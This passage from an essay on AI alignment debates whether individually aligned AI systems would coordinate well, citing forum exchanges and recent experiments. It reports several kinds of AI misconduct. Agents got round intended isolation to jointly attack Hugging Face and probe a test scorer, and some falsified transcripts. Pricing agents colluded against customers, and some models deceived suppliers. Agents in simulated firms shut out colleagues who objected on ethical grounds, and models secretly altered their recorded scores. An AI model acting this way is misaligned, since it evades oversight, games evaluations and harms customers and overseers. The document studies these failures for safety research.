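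Similar AIs may also find it easier to collude. Two copies of one model can predict each other well, and Drexler listed similarity among the conditions that help collusion. But similar AIs can still want conflicting things. Two copies that each want to keep running will disagree if there is only enough electricity for one. And an alignment method that fails everywhere could leave different AIs with quite different goals.

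### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed that many AI agents could join forces without being asked. The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability and meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack. Of 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon took part.

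Mistakes in the test had given many of the agents impossible tasks. They still aimed for a passing score and believed an automated scorer would catch them if they cheated. According to METR, they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and much less to steal answers. They recognised the attack as unethical but joined it because they thought it would help the other agents' research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

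The agents were fairly well organised. One of them handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing to learn something useful for the group. Others recruited agents for these experiments, often choosing ones that had little time left, and sometimes pressured them heavily. Some of the cooperation broke down into conflict.

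None of this required superintelligence, a treaty on dividing the universe or proof that anybody's promises were sincere. That supports the *Common-Sense Case*, which says AIs can combine without such things. But these agents had an unusually easy problem, because a general way to fool the scorer would have helped all of them, and one agent's success would have taken nothing from another. Yudkowsky's staple-maker and paperclip-maker, by contrast, have to divide something they both want.

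The attack also met most of Drexler's conditions for easy collusion. The agents had similar training and tasks, they could exchange messages for days, and the plan did not need every agent to take part. About 500 agents on the board stayed out of the attack without stopping it. The large number of agents, which should have made collusion harder, did not prevent it, probably because a few defectors could not spoil the plan. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents from communicating, a safeguard Drexler recommends, but failed. Developers who want to rely on isolation will have to make it work against agents that are looking for a way around it.

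METR's account has some weaknesses. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis of about 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents that were often unreliable. Agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though only on a small scale as far as METR could see. These problems could affect the exact figures, but they cast little doubt on the main finding that hundreds of agents worked together on the attack.

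The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model that OpenAI described as highly persistent, but all of them came from one developer. The agents' behaviour is evidence that similar AIs can go wrong together, but it is little evidence about whether AIs from rival companies, with different goals and something to lose by trusting each other, would do the same. That may depend on why the agents were so willing to help their peers. If their willingness was a quirk of OpenAI's training, another company's models might have refused to help, or even reported the agents. If most ways of training capable agents produce it, rivalry between companies would offer much less protection. METR's investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

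## Would aligned systems solve the coordination problem themselves?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face organised themselves in less than a week, although nobody had asked them to. Aligned systems might organise just as quickly for a better purpose, such as drafting the treaties and inspection schemes that their principals need. People who had learned to align a single system would then have little more to do to solve the coordination problem.

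In 2021, Kosoy, Shulman and Christiano each defended a version of the idea that aligned systems would solve the coordination problem themselves. They were arguing against Critch, in the comments on his post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. If the three were right, aligned systems could still fail together, but people could leave most of the work of preventing this to the systems.

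### Asking one system to design the next

Kosoy restated Critch's argument before answering it. A company can often make its AI more capable by making it less well aligned. In a competitive market, companies that refuse to do this lose business, so they all move towards less aligned AI. If their AIs could strike deals with each other, the companies could agree to keep them well aligned. AIs that bargain well would also make their companies more money, so companies would want them once someone worked out how to build them.

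Kosoy thought this had merit but saw a shortcut. A company whose AI is aligned but bad at cooperating can ask that AI to design another that cooperates well. The AI may also have a reason to make itself better at cooperating, if it sees even a small chance that other AIs will do the same.

The two fishing companies show how this could work. Each earns 3 if both limit their catch and 1 if both fish hard. Suppose a system can turn itself into a conditional cooperator, which limits its catch only if it can see that the other system is one too. It still fishes hard and earns 1 against an ordinary system, but it earns 3 against another conditional cooperator. If the chance of meeting one is *p*, changing raises its expected profit from 1 to 1 + 2*p*, so it gains whenever *p* is above 0.

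That assumes nobody can fake it. Suppose an ordinary system passes itself off as a conditional cooperator with probability *e*, and so earns 5 while the other earns nothing. Changing then pays only if

*e* < 2*p* / (1 + 3*p*).

If half of all systems are conditional cooperators, another system benefits from becoming one as long as fewer than 40 per cent of fakes succeed. If only one in a hundred is a conditional cooperator, that share must be below 2 per cent. So the first systems to change need to be very good at detecting fakes, but later ones do not.

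Kosoy called it plausible that solving single-system alignment would also solve cooperation, but wanted much more research on the question. In an earlier discussion with Critch, she had written that very capable AIs might be good at coordination automatically, though nobody could guarantee it. She also said that if single-system alignment was flawed, it might be better for AIs to be bad at coordinating. Unaligned systems could plot together using the same skills that help aligned systems keep a treaty. This is a real argument for working on alignment first, and it holds at any takeoff speed. But it applies only to research that makes AIs better at dealing with each other, and not to treaties between governments or inspectorates that can enter data centres, which give unaligned AIs no such help.

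### Advisers who tell governments the truth

Shulman relied more on governments than on deals between machines. He assumed only that a government's own AI would be aligned well enough not to lie to it about a coming extermination. Very capable AI advisers would then tell the leaders of every major power that unregulated AI was likely to kill them along with everybody else. They would also help each government spot and stop any domestic company whose AI threatened to overthrow it.

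Shulman thought the concentration of economic power made a bargain between countries easier. When he wrote, the world economy was above $130 trillion. The United States accounted for more than $20 trillion of that, or more than $40 trillion together with its NATO allies and Japan, and China accounted for more than $14 trillion. AI and computing were even more concentrated. A handful of powers could therefore force everyone else to slow down, and could accept a large alignment tax without falling behind smaller countries. They had already regulated companies and invaded small countries for much weaker reasons.

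Critch agreed that a bargain would solve the problem but doubted that people were on course to make one. Good advice alone does not produce an agreement. In the fishing example, each company already knows exactly what will happen but still does better by fishing hard.

The governments Shulman describes may be in a different position. He compared their motive to the motive for avoiding nuclear war, and contrasted it with the altruism that the best climate policy would need. Suppose two governments each decide whether to limit what automated companies may do. The table gives one government's chance of a catastrophe over the next ten years.

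| | Other government sets limits | Other government does not |
|---|---|---|
| **This government sets limits** | 1% | 20% |
| **This government does not** | 5% | 15% |

A government that sets limits alone falls behind and is still exposed to the other's AI, so it does better to set limits only if it expects the other to. But once both have set limits, neither gains by dropping them. Economists call this an assurance game. With these figures, a government should set limits if it is more than about 56 per cent sure that the other will. Honest advisers could get both governments to set limits by explaining the risks to them and helping each to check on the other. In the prisoner's dilemma that the fishing companies face, advisers would also have to arrange a penalty or a binding promise.

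So the dispute depends partly on which of these games governments would be playing. A sudden, visible threat to everybody looks like the assurance game. Critch was more worried about a slow decline, as in his story of the two cultures, where no single step is big enough to make the leaders cooperate. An honest adviser could show the leaders how the steps add up, which weakens the story, but they would have to care about the overall decline before they lost the power to act on it.

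People might not want to hear an honest adviser's warning. Another writer on AI risk gave the example of an AI trained to make people fall in love with it, which could change what they want more thoroughly than any argument could. The writer doubted that most people would want protection from such an AI. An adviser that does what its principal wants can warn the principal, but can't force the principal to act without being disloyal.

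Shulman thought reasonably good alignment of each AI with its principal would remove "a supermajority of the risk". This was a judgement about probabilities, and he gave no model for it. But he thought the United States and China might knowingly take "gargantuan risks" even with advice from aligned AIs, though he considered this unlikely. He also said his argument would weaken if AI let tiny firms or countries match the great powers before those powers could stop them.

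### Why would a loyal company ruin its owners?

Christiano doubted that the companies in the Production Web were aligned. He argued that an aligned company would automate, trade and produce as efficiently as any other, but its shareholders would still decide what to do with the proceeds. He asked Critch to name a decision by which such a company would ruin its shareholders. If food and oxygen ran short, an AI able to keep its factories powered could work as hard to keep its owners alive. In Christiano's view, the AIs in the story know that they could do far better for their principals, "but they don't care".

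Critch replied that boards would choose to give up control. Regular meetings with the board slow a company down, so the board tells its automated chief executive to act without consulting it. The AI may warn that its decisions will then suit the board less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this. On Critch's account, the boards have at least made the choice knowingly, but whether such an AI still counts as aligned is a separate question.

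A commenter asked why the chief executives would not then arrange a joint slowdown. The commenter expected several of them to see the danger independently, propose a scheme to their boards and start negotiating with the other companies. Critch had briefly mentioned antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. An AI could quickly draft a good agreement, but companies could not safely sign it until a legislature or regulator allowed them to. People would have to do this part of the coordination themselves, and they could start before the AI existed.

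Another commenter thought Christiano had been too kind to ordinary companies, which try to raise their share price and often harm their shareholders. Suppose an investor owns a tenth of two rival companies. If one gains $10 million by destroying $30 million of the other's value, its share price rises but the investor loses $2 million. An AI loyal only to the company's share price would still do this. So it matters a great deal whether the AI's principal is the company or its shareholders.

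Christiano and Critch also disagreed about how much it costs a company or country to look after people. Christiano supposed that most of the economy saves and reinvests 99 per cent of its income, while somebody who cares about people saves 95 per cent and spends the rest on them. He estimated that this person's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000 times larger. If wealth grows in proportion to savings, the fall is even smaller, since

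10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69,

which leaves more than two thirds of the original share. Somebody who saved only half of their income would keep about 1 per cent of it. Christiano's optimism therefore depends on people needing only a small part of a very rich economy, which he thought they would.

Critch agreed that preserving human values would be a tiny disadvantage in the long run, but not that it would be tiny early on. He feared that cultures trying to preserve human values would compete by copying or investing in the most ruthless organisations, which would then work together against those cultures. He also thought simple values such as "produce more" might be easier to cooperate on than complicated ones. Christiano asked for an example and considered American and Chinese widget industries that both want to make as many widgets as possible. If American firms gave their methods away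 to Chinese firms, they would lose ground to American firms that sold theirs. He saw no reason why the two industries would cooperate better than the two countries.

Critch answered that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. That is true, but it does not explain why AIs that represent people could not make equally good deals. At the end of the exchange, Critch was planning another post to clear up the confusion.

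Critch's own fast version of the Production Web seems to support Christiano on this point. Its automated organisations are excellent negotiators. They broker a deal to rid the world of nuclear weapons, using drones to frighten some leaders into agreeing, and three of them later divide the Earth's surface to avoid a war. People die out because none of the organisations cares enough about them, so better bargaining would not have helped.

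Critch said he would reconsider where the next researcher should go if trillion-dollar technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies want. Christiano thought early researchers still had a lot of influence, because so few people were working on alignment and a field cannot grow quickly when more researchers are suddenly needed. He also expected customers to be satisfied with systems that only appeared to do a good job, so companies might stop paying for alignment before it was good enough. Critch has no good answer to this if the faults stay hidden until AIs are much more powerful.

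### A war between loyal systems

The Flash War is harder to blame on misaligned systems. Two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each has promised to destroy the other if it detects an attack. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically. In another, officers have public orders to retaliate when the system reports an attack. In both versions, a malfunction in one country sets off a war that kills everyone. The officers don't prevent it because they act on the system's report.

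Critch accepted that more reliable detectors would help. But a false alarm is this dangerous only because two countries that distrust each other have responded to each other's threats with their own. He noted that other researchers might call this a structural risk, one that comes from the situation the parties are in.

Shulman had said that stories like the Production Web were very hard to tell without an extreme failure of alignment. A commenter therefore offered a version of the Flash War in which the AIs are mostly aligned:

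1. Leaders hand over most military decisions to AIs, in the mistaken belief that the AIs are very good at them.
2. The AIs commit themselves to retaliate at the slightest provocation. They tell their leaders about this and sincerely persuade them that it is the best strategy.
3. Something triggers the commitments. The fighting moves too fast for people to intervene, or the leaders think their best chance is to leave it to the AIs.
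4. Neither side knows how determined the other is, and the AIs fight on until everyone is dead or civilisation cannot recover.

Nobody betrays anyone in this story. The AIs are loyal, but they are bad at bargaining and do not know it.

Shulman found it implausible that leaders would completely and irreversibly hand over such decisions to systems so incompetent. If an AI was powerful enough that leaders would let it launch nuclear weapons on its own, he expected it "to not be awful at forecasting that risk". More generally, according to another reply, negotiations might still end in mutual destruction, but this should rarely be a surprise, because the AIs should have given realistic odds beforehand.

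The commenter was less sure that leaders could tell a competent system from an incompetent one. Leaders might see an AI outperform people in many other fields and assume it was equally good at this one, particularly if they feared falling behind. Governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. If leaders did judge their systems correctly, it might be because researchers had already built realistic simulations and ways to inspect how an AI reasons about its rivals. In that case, research on cooperation would deserve part of the credit that Shulman gave to alignment.

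This kind of error is hard to catch when the event is rare. Suppose an AI puts the chance of an accidental war at one in a thousand each year, when the true chance is one in fifty. Ten years without an accidental war are 99 per cent likely if the AI is right and 82 per cent likely if it is wrong, so leaders could use the system for a decade without discovering the error. They would have to test it on something more frequent, such as border incidents or simulated crises, and hope that its accuracy there carries over to accidental wars.

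History gives Shulman some support. A third commenter pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had many nuclear near misses but no nuclear war, which suggests that something strongly pulls people back from the worst outcome. But the people involved often had minutes or hours to doubt a warning, and they would not have that time in the Flash War.

The two sides stopped disputing whether an AI would be loyal, which narrowed their disagreement. They never agreed on how likely leaders are to trust a system that cannot recognize its own limits.

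### Delegation games

In 2024, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood published a mathematical model that separates loyalty from skill. In what they call a delegation game, several principals each leave their decisions to an AI. The principals and the AIs may all want different things. The model measures four properties:

- Individual alignment is how closely an AI's preferences match those of its own principal.
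- Collective alignment is how far the members of a group, whether AIs or principals, want the same things as each other.
- Individual capability is how well an AI gets what it wants, given what the others do.
- Collective capability is how close the AIs come, together, to the best total result by their own standards. This is what people usually call cooperation.

The model measures alignment as the distance between preferences after putting them on a common scale. The common scale removes differences in scoring that don't reflect different preferences. For example, an AI that scores three outcomes 0, 5 and 10 has the same preferences as one that scores them 20, 25 and 30.

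It also needs a fifth property, calibration, which concerns how much weight the AIs' bargain gives to each party. If every AI is individually competent, a simplified version of the main result is

principals' loss ≤ cooperation failure + misalignment + miscalibration,

where the loss is the gap between the principals' total welfare and the best they could have had.

Suppose two farmers each put an AI in charge of their water supply. If each AI digs half of a shared canal, each farmer gains 10, but half a canal is worth nothing. If both AIs dig wells, each farmer gains 2. A second canal route would give the upstream farmer 13 and the downstream farmer 4. The farmers can lose out in four ways.

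| What is missing | What happens | Farmers' total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The AIs build the canal along the first route. | 20 |
| Individual alignment | Both AIs prefer wells, whatever the farmers want. | 4 |
| Collective capability | Both AIs want the canal, but neither can be sure that the other will dig. | 4 |
| Individual capability | Both AIs dig, but one misjudges the slope and no water flows. | 0 |
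| Calibration | The bargain counts the upstream farmer three times as heavily and picks the second route. | 17 |

In the last case, both AIs are loyal and skilful, and no other outcome would be better for both farmers. They still lose 3 in total because one of them got too much weight. How much the weighting matters depends on collective alignment. If the farmers were a couple who split everything, each would get 10 from the first route and 8.5 from the second, so both would want the first whatever the weighting.

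Sourbut, Hammond and Wood proved that each property can be high or low regardless of the others, and that people need all of them to be high to guarantee a good outcome. In simulated games, the average loss rose and fell with the formula's upper limit, and the worst losses came close to that limit. People can still get a good outcome by luck. For example, two AIs that both wrongly prefer wells do no harm if the canal would have leaked.

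The result does not refute Kosoy, because a loyal AI could still bring about cooperation even though the model treats loyalty and cooperation as separate quantities. Shulman's argument falls outside the model, which assumes that principals never act for themselves, while he describes governments that hear a warning and step in.

In the model, delegation is least likely to help with the weights. Loyal AIs have good reason to correct a misjudged slope or find a way to trust each other, since both farmers gain. They have no such reason to fix the weights, and an AI loyal to the upstream farmer should defend the 13.

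*Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* objects that people disagree about how others should behave, so AIs loyal to different people will pursue conflicting goals and create disputes faster than courts or parliaments can settle them. No single AI can act as judge, because the other people and their AIs have not accepted its authority. The post concludes that only democratic procedures can give a settlement that authority. This goes too far as a general rule, since companies and countries often accept unelected arbitrators. But they agree on the arbitrator and the consequences of ignoring a ruling before they know who will lose. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs together design a new AI to enforce their treaty. People could accept such an AI only if they could check whose interests it served.

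### What can wait for aligned superintelligence

Even if aligned systems could solve most coordination problems, they might arrive too late. In 2025, the philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse warned against leaving a problem to an aligned superintelligence when the problem comes before the superintelligence does, or when the chance to deal with it passes early.

Their test can be written much like Byrnes's sum for alignment research. Let *H* be the number of years until aligned AI is good enough to solve the problem, *R* the number people then need to agree on its solution and put it into effect, and *W* the number until it is too late. The problem can wait if

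*H* + *R* ≤ *W*.

A slower takeoff makes *H* longer, but it may make *W* longer too. Suppose aligned AI becomes good enough to propose a solution 60% of the way through the takeoff, and people need three years to act on it. The solution is in place after six years if the takeoff lasts five years, and after fifteen if it lasts twenty.

| When it is too late | Five-year takeoff | Twenty-year takeoff |
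|---|---|---|
| Four tenths of the way through the takeoff | Year 2: cannot wait | Year 8: cannot wait |
| Eight tenths of the way through | Year 4: cannot wait | Year 16: can wait |
| In year 8, whatever happens in AI | Can wait | Cannot wait |

If AI causes the problem late in the takeoff, a slower takeoff gives people more time to use aligned AI against it. If the deadline has nothing to do with AI, as when a treaty expires, a slower takeoff means aligned AI may not arrive in time to help. If the problem has to be solved before aligned AI is good enough to help, people have to solve it themselves however fast the takeoff is, though a slower one gives them more years to do it.

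The race to build powerful AI belongs in the top row of the table, because aligned systems cannot help developers agree to take enough care until somebody has built them. Shulman made a similar point when he dismissed technical research on groups of AIs. He thought aligned systems could do that research once they were smart enough, and that the more important coordination problems came earlier, "between humans in the development phase". His argument is a good reason to put off designing bargaining software for superintelligences, but not to put off an agreement between the companies building them.

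A fair agreement may also be easier to reach early. Suppose two companies are racing for a prize worth 100, and the race itself would use up 20 of that. If each has an even chance of winning, each expects 40 from the race and would accept an equal split of 50 each. Once one company has a 90 per cent chance, it expects 72 and will refuse 50. The two could still make a deal, but the weaker company would get at most 28. Aligned advisers who arrived at that stage could help them avoid the waste but could do little to restore the equal split.

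More time can also mean more parties to a deal. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* says people could survive a world of several superintelligences under human control if only "a handful" existed and a few governments controlled them. If each power has a 99 per cent chance of never using its AI to start a catastrophe, five powers have about a 95 per cent chance of avoiding one, but two hundred have only about a 13 per cent chance. Shulman's bargain needs small numbers for the same reason. A long takeoff in which the technology keeps spreading could therefore let the best opportunity for a deal pass, even as it gives alignment researchers the extra years they want.

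The same author believed that people could solve alignment, at least in the sense of making an AI do what one person wants, but was not sure about continuing to help with that work until its likely consequences were clearer. The author asked readers for help but found none of their suggestions workable.

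## How groups of AI models behave in experiments

Kosoy, Shulman and Christiano argued about AI systems that did not yet exist. Researchers can now test a smaller version of their claim by putting language models into games, markets and simulated companies to see whether models that behave well alone also behave well together. Often they don't, but bad group behavior does not automatically support the critics of single-system alignment.

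### Whose failure is it?

A bad result supports the critics only if every AI did what its own principal wanted and the harm came from how the AIs interacted. That is a group failure, like the one in the fishing bay. If an AI disobeyed or misled its principal, single-system alignment failed, however many other AIs took part. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked as a group, but OpenAI didn't want any of them to do so, so better alignment of each agent might have prevented the attack. An AI can also fail its principal through incompetence, and in delegation games such failures are counted separately from disloyalty.

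This rule can be hard to apply because most experiments represent the principal with only a line or two of instructions. A shop owner who tells an AI to make as much money as possible probably also wants it to obey the law, even if the instructions don't say so. The harm may also fall on outsiders, such as the customers of two shops whose AIs keep prices high. This is still a group failure, since keeping prices high takes both AIs and neither has failed its owner.

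### Sharing a common resource

In 2024, the GovSim experiment tested whether groups of language models could live off a renewable resource without using it up. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) recounts that most groups failed. The models in that test are long out of date, but newer ones also have trouble with similar games.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested three small, cheap models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini). They asked each model to write a strategy in plain words and then turn it into a program. Half the requests used words such as "altruistic" or "collective", and the other half used words such as "selfish" or "self-interested". The programs then played each other for 20 rounds without communicating or knowing who had done what.

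In one game, each player has one unit and can keep it or contribute it to a common fund. The fund doubles and is split equally, so each player ends a round with 2 units if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. A player who contributes gets back half of that unit in a group of four, but only about 0.03 of it in a group of 64. In a large group, the others will also hardly notice one missing contribution, so a selfish player has little to fear from them.

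Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant. Users could see how well others were doing and tended to copy the model and the kind of instruction that earned more. The table shows the users' total benefit after about 2,000 rounds of copying, on a scale from 0 per cent (the worst possible total) to 100 per cent (the best).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
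| Contributing to a common fund | 65% | 4% |
| Getting enough people to help prevent a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a resource that regrows | 91% | 15% |

In the large groups, most users ended up with selfish assistants. In the common fund game, users earned about 1.04 per round when they could all have earned 2. This is the clearest group failure among the recent experiments because the assistants followed their instructions. The users caused it by copying whoever was ahead.

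Some of the losses had other causes. When 64 Gemini assistants were instructed to serve the group, they still got only about half the possible benefit from the shared resource, because they failed to coordinate even though they had the same goal. GPT's selfish assistants nearly always kept their money when most of the group was selfish. Gemini's selfish assistants contributed far more often in every round except the last, and even groups made up only of them did well in the common fund game. So a model can interpret "selfish" in a way that leaves everybody better off. This gives some support to Kosoy's hope that loyal AIs will learn to cooperate.

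Willis and colleagues describe their results as signs of risk, not predictions. Their players had only two moves and could not revise their programs. Their simulated users had no brand loyalty and could switch freely. The assistants were also not allowed to communicate. This limit matters most for this debate, because Kosoy and Shulman expect aligned AIs to warn people and negotiate.

Making models more capable doesn't reliably make them cooperate better. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length before acting often took advantage of other players in a public-goods game, while more traditional models kept cooperating. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) gave agents a task in which they lost nothing by sharing information. OpenAI's o3 still held information back to bargain with, and called one piece "a great bargaining chip", although the task had no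 market. GPT-4.1-mini hardly ever did this but performed badly because it was not competent enough. Withholding information that o3 could freely share doesn't help a principal who wants the group to succeed, so this behaviour looks more like a failure of the individual model than of the group.

How a company trains its models seems to affect their cooperation and trust more than their capability does. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that which company made a model accounted for more of the variation in cooperation and trust than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation did. If so, developers can influence how their models treat each other, and training single models could achieve some of what critics want from research on groups.

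### High prices without an agreement

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) let two language models set prices for competing firms. They told each model to maximise its firm's long-run profit and said nothing about cooperating. The models could not exchange messages, but they quickly reached prices well above the competitive level.

Small changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices. Prices were higher when the instructions repeated that long-run profit was what mattered, and lower when they mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Many owners would think these instructions meant the same thing. To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues rewound some sessions and replaced a model's notes with a warning about price wars. The model then set much higher prices. In the 2026 version of the paper,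 the main result also holds for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than those in the original experiments.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran a harder test with four firms, using the cheapest current model from each of four companies. Each market lasted 200 periods, and Lee ran each combination of models 20 times. Each product cost 1 to make. The competitive price was 1.33, and a monopolist owning all four firms would have charged 2.05. In the table, 0 per cent means the firms made only the competitive profit, and 100 per cent means they made as much as the monopolist would have.

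| Model used by all four firms | Share of the extra monopoly profit | Average price | Runs close to monopoly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 1.91 | 17 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% | 2.29 | 16 of 20 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% | 1.51 | 5 of 20 |
| GPT-5 nano | −15% | 2.62 | 4 of 20 |

The Claude markets are good evidence of a group failure. The owners asked for profit and got it at customers' expense. The GPT markets are different, because prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying and the owners earned less than they would have in ordinary competition. The agents' plans contained no calculation of profit, so this was incompetence. In four of the Gemini runs, prices stuck at 3.00 and the firms made less than half the competitive profit, while the agents described the situation as stable cooperation.

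Even the successful agents may have served their owners imperfectly. A firm that cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would have raised its profit for that period from 0.20 to 0.34. After the first 30 periods, Claude and Gemini agents responded to a new undercut with a price cut of their own only about one time in five, so an agent that undercut the others might have kept the extra profit for a while. The owners did well together partly because their agents didn't compete very hard.

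Using different models did not reliably protect customers. When two firms used Gemini and two used Claude, they captured 92 per cent of the extra profit a monopoly would make. This was more than either model captured alone, although the increase was not statistically significant once Lee corrected for the number of comparisons. When each firm used a different model, the figure fell to 2 per cent, compared with an average of 40 per cent across the four single-model markets. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) also found that a language model could not keep prices high against an older kind of algorithm that learns by trial and error, because the algorithm did not recognise the model's signals.

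Telling the agents not to collude may not work either. Lee reports that in *Institutional AI* (2026), a ban in the agents' instructions did not reduce collusion, but an outside system that enforced the rules did. If an agent keeps colluding after its owner has forbidden it, it is no longer doing what its owner wants, so the same high price becomes a failure of single-system alignment. Even so, the critics would recommend the outside enforcement that worked.

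Lee used cheap models with as little reasoning as their makers allow, so the exact figures may not apply to stronger ones. Andon Labs, a company that has AI models run simulated businesses, tests models closer to the frontier. Its vending machine test gives a model $500 and a simulated year to make money, either alone or in competition with other models. Its results in 2026 changed from one round to the next:

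- In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 joined price cartels less often than earlier models did. It also made less money.
- In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 was the only one of three competing models to propose fixing prices. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8, according to NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*.
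- In a later round, described in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it.
- In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion among the three newest models. All three deceived their suppliers, however. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for.

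The September round supports the defenders, because the newest models did not work together against customers. But it included only four competitive games, and the opponents changed from round to round, so it doesn't show steady improvement. Fable 5 had already reversed the progress that Andon Labs saw in Opus 4.8. The lies to suppliers are a matter for single-system alignment or the law, because one model can cheat a supplier without help from the others.

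### Companies made of aligned agents

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, provides the most direct comparison of a model alone with the same model in a group. The researchers set up a simulated consultancy, in which agents with different jobs emailed each other, and a software team, in which a manager divided the work among programmers. All the agents in an organisation ran on the same model and worked towards a common goal. The researchers also gave the same task to a single agent and, for the consultancy tasks, asked it to imagine the discussion among the staff.

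Each of the 12 tasks set business success against ethics. Ten were to write a business plan for a situation in which a real company had got into trouble with an American regulator. One client, for instance, was a regional bank that wanted higher profits. The lender Countrywide had raised its profits through discrimination and paid a $335 million settlement. The other two were to write software that recommended news articles and software that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

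With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better at business and worse at ethics than single agents, which scored 2.92 points higher for ethics on a seven-point scale. Part of this gap arose because the single agents refused more tasks, but it was still 2.27 points when Shen and colleagues left out the refusals. An AI model had done the scoring, so the researchers also asked people to rate 74 of the business plans without telling them which kind of system had written each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave the single agents' plans an average of 0.72 and the organisations' plans 0.38.

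The records suggest two reasons. First, because the work was divided up, an agent preparing financial projections, for example, did not think about whether the whole plan was ethical. Second, when agents did object, others ignored their emails and then stopped including the objectors. In the software team, one agent wrote a program that promoted as much misinformation as possible, and another approved it despite having written a more balanced one itself.

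Shen and colleagues conclude that alignment "does not compose by default". Großmann had complained that earlier experiments did not establish that the individual agents were aligned, and Shen and colleagues' experiment only partly resolves this problem. The agent that looked up figures may have done nothing wrong. But the agents that cut off a colleague for raising ethical objections were already departing from the standards Anthropic had trained them to follow, and tests of a single agent had not revealed this. Whether the organisations were aligned also depends on who the principal is, since they gave the client more of what it had asked for but ignored limits that their developer wanted them to respect.

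A newer model behaved much better in two of the three settings. The table gives the ethics gap between single agents and organisations, in points out of 100.

| Setting | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 48 | 5 |
| Sepsis treatment | 15 | 1 |
| News recommendations | 14 | 14 |

This is probably the best experimental evidence for the defenders. In the consultancy and sepsis tasks, Opus 4.5 improved the organisations much more than the single agents, so it did not simply make every system more cautious. One would expect this if better alignment of each agent carries over to the group. In the news task, it improved both equally, so the gap remained. The organisations' business advantage over a single agent also shrank, from 55 points to 6 in the consultancy. A company that had adopted organisations for that advantage might prefer the older model.

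Another Anthropic model, Sonnet 4, showed a large gap, but OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low for ethics even when working alone, and GPT-5-mini had trouble formatting emails correctly. Shen and colleagues note that they tested only two kinds of organisation, that regulators' cases are an imperfect guide to what is wrong, and that their human raters were not ethics experts.

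### Training models to win

The experiments so far used models without training them further. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) examined what happens when people train models to beat competitors. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another model played 20 different customers, voters or readers, who compared two messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the two small models on the winning messages. In a second version, the models also learned to predict what the audience had thought.

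The table compares each model before and after the second kind of training. The middle column shows how far the trained model's success rate exceeded 50 per cent when it competed against its earlier version. The last column shows how many of the trained model's messages GPT-4o judged to contain false or misleading claims.

| Task | Model | Gain in success rate | Deceptive messages |
|---|---|---|---|
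| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases. The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation on social media, is the increase from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of Qwen's posts. Llama's disinformation fell on the same task. The paper's summary also pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3 per cent raised deceptive marketing by 5.7 per cent.

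The models had instructions to be truthful, so by the rule for telling the two kinds of failure apart, this is a failure of single-system alignment. *The Missing Half* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes another case, which is the same kind of failure because no developer wants false records of its own training. The researchers told three small models that only the most accurate would go on to the next stage of development, and models secretly altered the recorded scores.

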